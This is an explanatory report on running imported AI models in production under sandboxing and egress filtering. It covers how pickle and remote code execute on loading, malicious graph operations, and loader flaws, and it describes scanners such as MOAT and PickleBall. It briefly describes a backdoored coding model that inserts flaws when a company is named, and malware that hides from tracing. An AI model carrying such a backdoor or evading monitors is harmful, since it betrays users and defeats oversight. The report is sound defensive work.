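# Running imported AI models in production with restricted privileges and filtered network access

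## What runs when an imported model is served

An imported model is a trained machine-learning model that an organisation obtains from outside and runs on its own computers. Many are downloaded from Hugging Face, a public site where companies and individuals publish models. Running a model in-house keeps users' data off a provider's servers and lets the organisation modify the model, but nobody can fully inspect what is being run. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which people can't read like source code, and the accompanying files may contain instructions of their own.

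Operators restrict the software that runs an imported model by limiting which files, devices and network addresses it can reach, so that a malicious file or a flaw in the software does less damage. Engineers have long used such restricted environments, called sandboxes, for ordinary programs. Sandboxing a model is harder because its software needs access to a specialised processor and has to send answers out. The appropriate restrictions depend on which programs are running and what each of them reads.

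### The path of one request

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's internal assistant. The question first reaches the gateway, a separate, trusted program that checks who is asking and forwards the request to the inference engine, the software that loads the model and computes its outputs. The *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, a common open-source engine, describes how the engine divides the work among several processes, each a running program with its own region of memory.

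An API server process receives the request and puts the question into the model's chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are word fragments that each have a number. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, a personal analysis of the source code by hungchun0201, describes the remaining steps. The API server sends the token numbers over a local connection to a second process, the engine core, which schedules requests and manages the memory that holds intermediate results for text already processed. The engine core passes the work to worker processes, one for each graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many multiplications at once.

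The worker reaches the GPU through the GPU driver, the vendor's software for controlling the chip. The GPU combines the tokens with the weights, layer by layer, and produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The engine uses those scores to pick one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The API server turns the tokens back into words and streams them to the gateway, which passes them to the employee.

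A model in production runs as a group of processes. On a machine with four GPUs that share one copy of the model, vLLM runs six: one API server, one engine core and four workers. With eight GPUs and four copies, it runs 17: eight workers, an API server and an engine core for each copy, and one process to balance the load. The workers need access to the GPUs, while the API servers need to accept requests. An operator who puts all the processes in one container with one set of permissions gives each of them every permission that any of them needs.

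The gateway also limits which addresses callers can reach. vLLM can require a secret key, but according to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only addresses that begin with certain prefixes. Without a key, a caller who reaches the server directly can use `/invocations` to run the model, `/pause` to stop it, or `/update_weights` to alter it. *Security* therefore recommends placing a proxy in front of the engine that forwards only requests to explicitly listed addresses.

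### What the model artefact contains

The model artefact is the set of files in which a model is distributed. Weights make up almost all of its size. A model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each occupies about 810 gigabytes, and vLLM would split it across 16 GPUs, with roughly 50 gigabytes on each. The remaining files are tiny by comparison, and they determine which code handles the weights.

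vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* follows the loading of Qwen2-7B, an openly available language model. The engine starts with `config.json`, a text file of settings. One field gives the name of the model's architecture, `Qwen2ForCausalLM`, and vLLM looks that name up in its own registry to find the matching code. For a supported architecture, then, the code that performs the calculation comes from vLLM, and the artefact contributes a name and some parameters. The engine next loads the tokenizer files with a library from Hugging Face.

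vLLM then loads the weights. It looks first for safetensors, a weights-only format that stores numbers and their shapes but no instructions to execute. If the artefact has no safetensors files, vLLM falls back by default to an older PyTorch format that lacks this guarantee. An operator who wants to accept only weights-only files has to enforce this through the engine's load setting or by checking the directory beforehand.

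Some artefacts also include program code. When the standard library does not support an architecture, the publisher can supply Python files such as `modeling_my_model.py` and reference them in the `auto_map` field of `config.json`. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) gives a short example. vLLM imports such configuration code only if the operator starts it with `--trust_remote_code`. The publisher's Python then runs with whatever permissions the engine has.

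The chat template falls somewhere between data and code. It is usually written in Jinja, which has loops and conditions, and a program must evaluate it for each conversation. The GGUF format, which the llama.cpp engine uses, can store the template in the same file as the weights. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101* warns that a malicious template could execute code on the host while the model still performs normally.

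| Part | Typical file | What reads it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `*.safetensors` | GPU workers | The numbers in the calculation |
| Configuration | `config.json` | The engine at start-up | Which model code runs, and with what settings |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | Tokenizer library, for the API server | How text becomes tokens and tokens become text |
| Chat template | A Jinja file or a field in another file | Template library, for the API server | How a conversation becomes one text |
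| Optional code | `modeling_my_model.py` | Python, inside the engine | Anything the engine's permissions allow |

### Between the engine and the machine

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it controls the machine's files, memory, devices and network connections. To use any of these, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A worker makes a system call to open a weights file. When a user's message includes the web address of a picture, the API server makes system calls to connect to that address and fetch the picture. Much of sandboxing consists of setting which of these requests the kernel refuses.

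Part of the GPU driver usually runs inside the kernel with full kernel privileges. On a Linux machine with an Nvidia card, a worker opens a device file such as `/dev/nvidia0` and sends commands to the driver through it. The operator cannot block this access because the worker needs it to use the GPU. A flaw in the driver could therefore let a compromised worker take control of the kernel, even if the operator has blocked every file and network address the worker does not need.

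A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives its own set of files, process list and, usually, network. An operator might put vLLM and the model directory in a container and leave out the customer database on the same machine. The container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker inside it can sometimes use a kernel flaw to escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on hardware that a program called a hypervisor simulates or assigns to it. If the operator runs vLLM in a virtual machine with its own GPU, an attacker who takes over that machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

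Egress is network traffic that a system initiates towards other systems. If vLLM is given the name of a Hugging Face model that it has not stored before, it downloads the files from the site at start-up. If it is given a local directory instead, it reads the model's configuration from there, which is one reason to fetch and check an artefact before production. Fetching a picture from a web address supplied by a user is also egress, and it is riskier because the user chooses the destination. A malicious user could supply the address of an internal service, such as the one at 169.254.169.254 that gives cloud machines information about themselves and often credentials. vLLM has a setting that restricts these downloads to an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations.

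The answer to the employee travels back over a connection that the gateway opened. A firewall that blocks every new outbound connection from the engine therefore still lets answers through, without filtering what they contain.

Least privilege is the principle that each program gets only the permissions its task requires. A worker needs to read the weights and use its GPU, but it does not need to modify the stored weights or hold the access token the organisation uses to download models. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines using one of its executors for Ray, a system for distributing work, it copies nearly all environment variables from the launching process to the workers by default. These variables often include access tokens, and the operator must list any that vLLM should not copy.

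### Models as programs

Engines such as vLLM depend on general frameworks for building and running models. The two best known are TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, which began at Facebook and which vLLM uses. Both projects state in their security policies that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. Both recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox.

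A TensorFlow model is a graph of operations that the framework executes. The available operations are powerful enough that TensorFlow's maintainers tell users to assume a malicious graph can execute arbitrary code. Even a file of saved values can do harm if the code that uses it is careless. For example, if a program builds a file path from a text value stored in the model, whoever wrote that value can choose which file the program accesses.

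PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as of release 2.6.0, recommends distributing weights separately from code and ranks safetensors as the safest way to load them. PyTorch's own loader is secure in weights-only mode, to the maintainers' knowledge, but has a larger attack surface. The policy says users must never load an untrusted file with that mode off. It also warns against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even a sandboxed one.

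A safetensors file that runs on an architecture built into the engine contains no instructions. The engine is the program, so "models are programs" is not literally true of such a file. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* explains why a sandbox is still useful. In practice, developers write the code that executes models in memory-unsafe languages, in which a bug can let crafted input overwrite the program's own memory. Chrome's developers therefore require a sandbox for any model that processes complex data from untrustworthy sources, as they would for other memory-unsafe code that processes such data. The risk exists even when the model is harmless, because a hostile picture can exploit a bug in the image decoder.

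The policies also determine who is responsible for dealing with the harm. TensorFlow recognises vulnerabilities only in uses that its policy describes as safe, which do not include running an untrusted model. A memory error in one of its operations counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. The operator is responsible for isolating users who share a server, so a lack of isolation is not a defect in TensorFlow. PyTorch similarly does not count anything covered by its advice on secure use as a vulnerability. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* has the same exclusion and tells users to always run untrusted models in an isolated environment.

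This is a reasonable position for the projects. Running a harmful script doesn't make a Python interpreter defective, and maintainers can't realistically promise that every possible model is safe to execute. However, organisations usually manage software flaws by watching for advisories and installing fixes, which only works if someone classes the behaviour as a flaw. If a malicious model does damage through a function that works as intended, there may be no advisory or fix, so an up-to-date framework with a clean vulnerability scan can still be unsafe for an untrusted model.

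Two database entries from 2026 show roughly which loader flaws the policy treats as vulnerabilities. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a crafted file corrupt memory even in the weights-only loader. Users had relied on that mode, which the policy describes as secure, so this was an ordinary vulnerability. PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) concerns a different PyTorch loader, for files in the `pt2` format. It records that an exploit was public and that the project had been told of the problem but had not yet responded. The entry gives no reason, so the lack of response may reflect the policy or just a backlog. Either way, operators who relied only on updates for protection had no fix to install.

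The maintainers of TensorFlow and llama.cpp have little confidence in screening models in advance as an alternative to isolating them. Both write that there is no reliable way to detect a malicious model, so they recommend a sandbox when users share models.

### Official guidance

Governments give the same advice, for example in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber-security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document expands on the deployment and maintenance sections of the earlier *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, and is meant for organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends sandboxing the environment that runs the model within hardened containers or virtual machines, and configuring firewalls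 with allowlists. It also advises organisations to inspect a new model in a secure development zone before running it in the enterprise environment, using scanners for malicious code if they have approved any.

This is a good list of what to do, but it gives almost no detail on how to do it. A single sentence covers the sandbox, the network monitoring and the firewall allowlist. It does not help a reader choose between a container and a virtual machine, which differ a good deal in what an attacker must break. The agencies do not discuss how a sandboxed process gets access to a GPU, or which destinations belong on the allowlist.

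A broader group of agencies, from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, published guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The full text, also available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is more specific about the artefact than the 2024 document. The agencies recommend formats that cannot execute code, which they say rarely have significant downsides. They also recommend that organisations keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. They note that GPUs and similar devices give attackers additional targets through their drivers and firmware.

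The newer guidance covers running the model in less detail. It has one sentence on least privilege for AI software. Its section on quarantine recommends that organisations hold external data sets on isolated systems until they have tested them, but its section on models has no equivalent. It does not recommend sandboxing a running model or filtering its outbound traffic, though its reading list includes the 2024 document. The agencies refer security staff to other technical guidance and frameworks for implementation.

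## How sandboxing a model differs from sandboxing ordinary code

Official guidance recommends a sandbox without explaining which harms it would stop. That depends on how the harm happens. The model's files can contain code that runs when the inference engine loads them. The model's computation can include framework operations that read files or use the network while it answers a request. A crafted file or request can trigger a bug in the engine, even if the model is harmless. Someone can also train bad behaviour into the weights without adding any unwanted code. A sandbox limits the damage from hostile code, hostile operations and engine bugs, but it can do very little about learned behaviour.

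### Four routes to harm

In March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face, presented as a version of Qwen2 with about 300 megabytes of weights. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, and loading it started a reverse shell, a command line that an attacker controls through a connection the victim's own machine opens. Ali and Case (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026) found it with ModelShield, their tool for running models and recording the resulting system calls. The platform's scanners had missed the model, and people had downloaded it 108 times over three days.

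An engine in a sandbox with no outbound network access would still have run this code, but the connection to the attacker would have failed. A sandbox can do little more here, because the attacker's code could still read every user's question and write every answer, just as the engine does. Operators can avoid most of the problem by requiring weights-only files and refusing the publisher's Python, but they then depend on the engine to apply that refusal everywhere. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes two model implementations inside vLLM that accepted remote code for some components even after the operator had refused it.

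A model can do harm without any smuggled code, because some of the operations in a TensorFlow graph can access files or send messages over a network. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that persist in a saved model. They used 20 of them to build an attack technique called TensorAbuse, which they demonstrated with four malicious models. The scanners at Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub and the open-source scanner ModelScan detected none of the four. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, have since examined the abuse of deep-learning functions to make malicious models.

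*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) describes four models that load without incident and then attack during inference. One reads a sensitive file, such as a private key, and sends it to a server. Another sends a request that reveals the victim's network address. A third writes a Python file that loads in place of a widely used library the next time a program imports it. The last adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. An operator who only loads such a model in an isolated environment will see nothing odd, and the attack can then run when the model is served on an unrestricted machine.

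Screening a model's graph for attacks is hard because ordinary models use some of the same operations. When Ali and Case ran current scanners on the four TensorAbuse models, ModelScan flagged two and ModelAudit flagged all four. Both scanners raised identical alarms on benign models with the same operations, so the alarms were of little use. Limiting the operations a model can call is more promising. Under Chromium's guidelines, a trusted process that hosts the model enforces this limit, and developers should disable custom operations that might parse complex data.

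How much this matters depends on the engine. When vLLM runs a supported architecture from safetensors files, the artefact supplies no graph, so it can't contain a TensorAbuse operation. Models outside TensorFlow can still do harm after loading. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, 22 acted during loading and 19 only when ModelShield ran them. The second figure probably overstates the risk for a server like vLLM, because some malicious files return an object that does harm only when called, and an engine that expects a table of weights may never call it.

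Engine bugs are the route most like ordinary software security. A malformed model file could make llama.cpp read and write outside its allotted memory, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025). In two releases of vLLM, anyone who could send requests to one interface could crash the server and potentially run code in it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*. More bugs are likely to turn up. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* describes research, presented in connection with that hacking conference, that identified ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp.

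Some inputs are riskier than others. TensorFlow's maintainers consider it safe to process untrusted files in eight formats, including PNG images and WAV audio, and recommend a sandbox for everything else. Chromium similarly exempts models that only tokenize text from its rule on complex data. That exemption seems a little too lenient for engines in general, and a text-only service still benefits from a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes a memory overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer that carefully manipulated text could trigger.

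A sandbox can't block harmful behaviour that a model has learned, because the process running the model does nothing abnormal. Suppose someone has trained a coding assistant to insert a subtle flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. The inference engine reads the model's weights, uses the GPU and returns text, as it does for any other answer. The harm occurs later, when a person or program acts on that text. Chromium's rule is that if an attacker can control any input to a model, developers must assume that the attacker controls all of its output. Restrictions on the tools a model can use also limit the effects of its behaviour, but they apply outside the process that runs the model.

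### A model compared with an ordinary service

An online shop's order service is an example of ordinary code. It records purchases, charges cards and sends confirmations, and its operator might well run it in a container with limited permissions. A language model in an inference engine differs from the order service in five ways that affect sandboxing.

| | Order service | Model in an inference engine |
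|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the system | Vary with each program and change as developers add features | Few kinds, and similar across models on one framework |
| Outbound connections | Database, payment provider, email | Usually none once the files are on disk |
| Hardware | Can do without most devices | Needs the GPU driver |
| Review before release | Developers can read the code and each change to it | Nobody can read the weights |
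| Sensitive data | Developers can often keep it away from risky components | Has to be in the prompt |

A model is easier to sandbox than ordinary code mainly because it interacts with the system in a narrower range of ways. Digregorio and colleagues compare models with text editors. One editor may legitimately use a cache directory that another never touches, so a single list of permitted actions won't fit all editors. PyTorch models, however, run on the same framework code, which makes much the same system calls even when the models' layers and weights differ. An operator can therefore write one list for the framework and reuse it for many models.

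Blocking egress is also easier, because the engine can compute an answer without contacting anything. But an engine that fetches pictures from addresses in users' messages needs some outbound access, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* warns that software managing vLLM can't easily distinguish the engine's own requests from those a malicious user caused. A model spread over several machines also needs a network between them. For some of this traffic, vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks, so the operator has to protect the machines by putting them on an isolated network. The operator knows which machines those are, so the list of destinations is still much shorter than the order service's.

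The GPU makes a model harder to sandbox than ordinary code. An operator can deny the order service access to nearly every device, but the worker needs access to the GPU driver. This is the main reason it is harder to choose between a container and a virtual machine for a model.

Changes to a model are also harder to review than changes to ordinary code. A developer can read the changed lines of code before release. Retraining a model may change all of its billions of parameters, and a reviewer can't tell from those differences whether someone has added harmful behavior. Testing helps, but mainly for the kinds of input that testers think to try. An operator therefore has less reason to relax restrictions on a familiar model than on ordinary code with a long record of reviewed changes.

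The most awkward difference is probably that a model often needs sensitive data to do its job. The usual way to sandbox a risky component is to keep valuable data out of it. A browser can decode a malicious picture in a process that holds only that picture, so an attacker who takes over the process gains little. But a model that summarises medical records has to read them. PyTorch advises withholding sensitive data from an untrusted model even when it is sandboxed, which would rule out many of the uses for which organisations run models in-house. The realistic alternative is to give the model the data and restrict how data can leave the sandbox, but this works only partly because the model's answer can itself carry sensitive data out.

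### MOAT: a list of permitted actions for each phase

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether models interact with the system in such narrow ways. Their design, MOAT, divides a model's use into three phases. During loading, the framework reads the artefact and rebuilds the model in memory. During inference, the model turns inputs into predictions without changing its weights. During training, the framework updates the weights. MOAT assigns each combination of framework and phase its own list of permitted actions, called an execution boundary.

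An action is any operation that makes the software interact with the machine. If *A* is the set of all actions and *E* the set expected in a given phase, the unexpected actions are those in *A* but not in *E*, written *A* \ *E*. Malicious actions are a subset of the unexpected ones. For software in general that subset may be small, because programs do many unusual but legitimate things. The hypothesis for models is that nearly all unexpected actions are malicious, which would let a monitor treat any unexpected action as suspect without raising many false alarms.

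MOAT starts from system calls, which are too coarse to use directly. On Linux, `mmap` can reserve empty memory or map a file's contents into memory, and `clone` can start a thread or a new process. MOAT uses each call's arguments to classify it as one of 12 kinds of action, such as reading a file, creating a process or accessing the network. It treats reading and writing the same file as different actions, and it also distinguishes between targets, such as the model's file and the system's password file.

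Six rules cover what a process may do while loading a PyTorch model. It can read the Python installation and the model's folder, write to PyTorch's temporary loading paths, print to the terminal, change its own local state and check the time. Keras, another framework, also needs to read some system libraries and memory information while loading a model, and to run `uname`, which reports the operating system's name. The Keras list for inference is much the same but omits the memory information and permits changes to memory protection. TensorFlow's inference list adds files that describe the processor. None of these four lists permits network access, and only the one for loading PyTorch models permits changes to files.

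The researchers built lists of expected actions for loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and for inference in TensorFlow, but not for training. To find these actions, they ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst then checked every new action on the assumption that the artefact was hostile, and narrowed any rule that an attacker could abuse. Each list has 4 to 21 entries, with only 27 distinct entries across all the lists. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst needs 10 minutes to 3 hours per new action and one or two working days for a new framework. The effort is modest because an operator can reuse a list across thousands of models.

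When MOAT runs, a controlling program first imports the libraries and completes other setup, so that the record doesn't include this activity. It then signals the tracer to start, calls the framework's loading or inference function, and signals the tracer to stop. The tracer pauses the process at each system call and compares the action with the list. The tested version logs violations but does not block them.

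#### Three tests

The first test of MOAT used 31 proofs of concept, small working demonstrations of attacks. Four were the TensorAbuse models, 23 exploited eight published vulnerabilities in Keras and PyTorch, and four exploited a Keras weakness that was not public at the time. To imitate attacks that no defender had seen before, the test used vulnerable framework versions or turned protections off, and it included no rules for particular attacks. MOAT detected all 31. Researchers had noticed the unpublished weakness while studying MOAT's logs of harmless models, which is a sign that the logs are informative.

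This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on how an attacker hides the code. It is weaker evidence about the variety of attacks, because the other 27 demonstrations were built around the same goals as TensorAbuse, which involve writing files in unusual places, reading private files or contacting a server. The test therefore covers only a few of the things an attacker might do once the code runs, and the lists forbid exactly those things.

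The second test of MOAT started with 88,789 model files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. Excluding files that were larger than 16 gibibytes or needed extra libraries left 77,974. MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious, with behaviour ranging from system commands to reverse shells. Zero false alarms in a collection this varied is impressive, and it supports the claim that models stay within narrow bounds. However, the test at this scale covered only loading. The manual check also covered only the flagged files, so the result doesn't show how many malicious models MOAT missed.

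Ali and Case tried to check what ModelShield, which also works by observing system calls, had missed. They ran several file scanners on 10,000 models and manually inspected all 565 that any scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. MOAT's stricter rule on file access might have caught the one that read the file. Eight models are too few for a reliable rate, but the misses suggest that a similar check on MOAT's collection could also find malicious models that MOAT missed.

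The third test used 334 models from earlier research, and MOAT's error count depends on how "malicious" is defined. The dataset's original labels, after small corrections, mark 80 models as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 of these as benign because they did nothing to the machine. Eighteen only printed a message, and the other three failed to run, looked for a missing script or prepared code without executing it. MOAT made no errors under the new labels. It raised no false alarms under the original labels either, but it missed all 21 of the disputed models, or 26.2% of those labelled malicious.

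The relabelling makes sense if the question is whether a model attacked the computer. But most operators deciding whether to admit a model would want to reject those files, because someone added code that didn't belong there, even if it only prints a greeting. Static tools, which examine a file without running it, did better in this respect and worse in others. PickleBall, which restricts what a file can do as it loads, missed nothing but rejected 20.5% of the benign models under the original labels. ModelScan missed seven malicious models and wrongly flagged 16 benign ones. The two approaches make different mistakes, which is a good argument for using both.

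#### Running cost and limits

On a laptop with the frameworks using only the CPU, MOAT's setup took between about 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and tracing added at most about 3.2 seconds. Tracing overhead grows with file size during loading, because reading a larger file takes more system calls. It depends little on model size during inference, because matrix multiplication makes no system calls. This is encouraging for large models, where most of the work is multiplication.

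MOAT's threat model covers only attacks on the machine that runs the model. It excludes learned misbehaviour, so a score of zero false negatives doesn't cover it. MOAT assumes that the framework is trustworthy, although a model may abuse the framework's functions. It also doesn't claim to resist attackers who adapt to it, for example with code that detects tracing and then does nothing malicious. MOAT reports no known malicious models that do this in practice, but that could change if tracing became common, because other malware already uses many of the relevant tricks.

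### From scanning to enforcement

MOAT describes a scanner but suggests that the scanner's lists could also be a basis for monitoring models in real time. Enforcement is in some ways easier than scanning, because a scanner has to trigger the bad behaviour during its analysis. Half of ModelShield's analyses finish within 12.3 seconds, and Ali and Case acknowledge that code which waits for a special input, a particular environment or a timer may never run in that time. Restrictions in production still apply if that code runs months later.

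Enforcement also doesn't depend on identifying which component made a system call, so a sandbox can refuse all outbound connections as long as nothing legitimate requires one. A sandbox log doesn't show whether a call came from the model, the framework or the surrounding software, and loading one model can produce thousands of calls. Digregorio and colleagues found that an older tracing tool wrongly flagged a harmless language model because one of its supporting libraries opened a network socket. ModelShield addresses this problem by tagging each call with the model operation that led to it.

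The error rates no longer apply under that last condition. A scanner's false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, but if a sandbox wrongly refuses a system call in production, the engine may crash and every user loses service. MOAT's record of no false alarms comes mostly from loading a file once, while a production server runs for weeks and handles requests that nobody tried in advance. The first image the server handles, or the first unusually long prompt, may cause a library to load files it hasn't needed before. MOAT avoided much of this by performing about 20 kinds of initialisation before tracing began. A production policy has to permit those steps or take effect after them.

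A serving engine also does things that MOAT's test programs did not. vLLM's processes exchange messages with each other, and its API server has to accept requests, so a complete ban on network actions would stop it from working. The lists for loading PyTorch and Keras models, and for inference in Keras and TensorFlow, permit no device access beyond printing to the terminal, so a GPU worker would need an added rule for the GPU's device files. That rule would do little to distinguish an attack on the driver from legitimate work, because both would use the same files. MOAT's evaluation did not include vLLM or llama.cpp.

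The method of enforcement would also have to change. Pausing a process at every system call is acceptable in a scan but slows a busy server, so Digregorio and colleagues recommend a mechanism with less overhead for production. One candidate is eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Another is seccomp, Linux's standard system-call filter, but it can't easily distinguish a read of the model's folder from a read of a private key. An operator using seccomp would have to enforce that distinction separately, most simply by leaving the key out of the engine's file system.

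The procedure therefore carries over better than the lists or the error rates. An operator can run the exact engine, GPU and mix of requests planned for production, record the actions and judge each one as if the model were hostile. The division into phases is useful because an engine finishes loading before it handles its first request, so the operator can permit what loading requires and then withdraw whatever inference doesn't need.

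## Inspecting and converting a model before it reaches production

An operator can keep many harmful files away from the serving process by examining each new model first, as the government agencies recommend. But some model files can be fully inspected only by loading them, which can run code. It is usually best to load such a file once, in a disposable environment, and save its weights in a format that can't contain code.

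### How a pickle file runs code

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format built into the language. PyTorch uses it for checkpoints, the files in which training programs store a model's weights. Pickle can save almost any Python object, including objects of a library's own types, because it stores a program that rebuilds the object. Python runs this program whenever someone loads the file.

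Python executes the program's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which later instructions take their inputs. Most instructions create ordinary values such as numbers and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the risky instructions as those that import a function or class by name, call it, or alter an existing object.

Legitimate files need these instructions too. When a program saves a tensor (a block of weights), the tensor's type supplies the name of a function that can rebuild it and the function's arguments. Pickle writes both to the file. When the file is loaded, Python imports the function, calls it with those arguments and puts the rebuilt tensor on the stack.

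An attacker can write a model file that names a harmful function, such as one that runs operating-system commands. Python will call that function before the loading program receives a model, so any check on the finished model comes too late. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

Pickle is still widespread. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% contained pickle files. The repositories with pickle files were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the total overstates how often users loaded a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for over 400 million.

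Newer models seem to use pickle much less. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 (929 of 10,023). The two studies sampled different populations, so the figures don't measure a decline directly. Operators can usually find recent language models in safetensors, but they may have no alternative to pickle for established image-recognition or speech models.

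### Code that the publisher supplies

Pickle instructions are hidden in the weights file, whereas `trust_remote_code` openly allows the publisher's Python code to run with the engine's permissions. Besides describing the model's architecture, that code can read files, start programs and use the network. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers in the online discussions it analysed wrongly believed the option only allowed a library to load metadata.

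On five model-sharing platforms, Siddiq and colleagues counted about 45,000 repositories with code that runs when a user loads the model, though their figures for the individual platforms add up to 46,097. Hugging Face had 36,697, or 1.74% of its repositories, and nearly two thirds of these were for generating text. They identified most of the repositories by their tags and file names. They probably counted some models twice, because one of the platforms, OpenCSG, had copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere.

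Few of these repositories are likely to be malicious. When Siddiq and colleagues searched them for known malware patterns, most matches were markers of file formats or virtual machines. But an operator who turns on the option trusts anyone who can change those files, including someone who takes over the publisher's account.

### What a weights-only format removes

A safetensors file begins with a list of each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. A loader reads the list and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors removes this way of running code, whatever the original contained.

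Conversion does not change the configuration, the chat template or any Python files. It also requires someone to load the pickle file once. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, is a safer way to do that. It still runs the file's instructions but lets them use only functions on a short allowlist.

That allowlist is too short for many models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would reject. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the forbidden functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, avoid the problem by turning the protection off, so anyone who calls flair's loading function loses the protection without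 choosing to.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the source code of the model's expected class to determine which types the object can contain, and permits only the functions needed to rebuild them. If a file references anything else, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses it. This lets a model load when the replaced part is, for example, a leftover training setting.

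Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. It stopped every malicious model and correctly loaded 201 (79.8%) of the benign ones. PyTorch's weights-only loader also stopped every malicious model but loaded only 157 benign ones. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, mostly because their files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded every benign model from 11 of the 16 libraries, so its usefulness depends a lot on which library an operator needs.

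PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models is not conclusive. Two earlier scanners had found 82 of the models, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two, so the collection may contain few unfamiliar kinds of attack. Ali and Case later found that one of the 84 contained no malicious code. PickleBall also can't rule out an attack that combines permitted functions in a harmful way, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

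### Flaws in safe-loading settings

Even a well-chosen allowlist depends on the loader to enforce it correctly, and PyTorch's loader has failed at this. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw that let a file run commands even with the weights-only setting on. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in 2.6.0. In the memory-corruption flaw of 2026, CVE-2026-24747, the loader didn't check that an instruction for filling a dictionary was acting on a dictionary, or that a file contained as much data as it declared. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists all versions before 2.10.0 as affected.

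Upgrading to 2.10.0 fixed that flaw but not the one in the `pt2` loader. In May 2026, the PyPA Advisory Database still listed no fixed version for the loader flaw, so operators could avoid it only by refusing `pt2` files from outside sources.

Keras has a similar setting, `safe_mode`, and a similar history. CVE-2025-1550 let attackers make Keras call Python functions of their choice by editing the configuration inside a model archive. Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-1550* lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 as affected, and Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) gives 3.9 as the first fixed version. Attackers could get around that fix by passing harmful arguments to Keras's own functions, according to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*. A third flaw, recorded in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), made Keras silently ignore `safe_mode` when it loaded the older `.h5` format.

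CVE-2026-4372 was a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. One field in `config.json` could make the library download and run Python from an attacker's repository, even with `trust_remote_code` off. Converting the weights to safetensors would not have protected operators, because the attack was in the configuration.

Sources differ on which installations were vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, while SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only with an optional package installed. Either way, upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the vulnerability. Loading the model without network access would also have stopped this attack, because the download would have failed.

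| Library and flaw | Setting that failed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | `weights_only=True` | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| PyTorch, CVE-2026-24747 | `weights_only=True` | Before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
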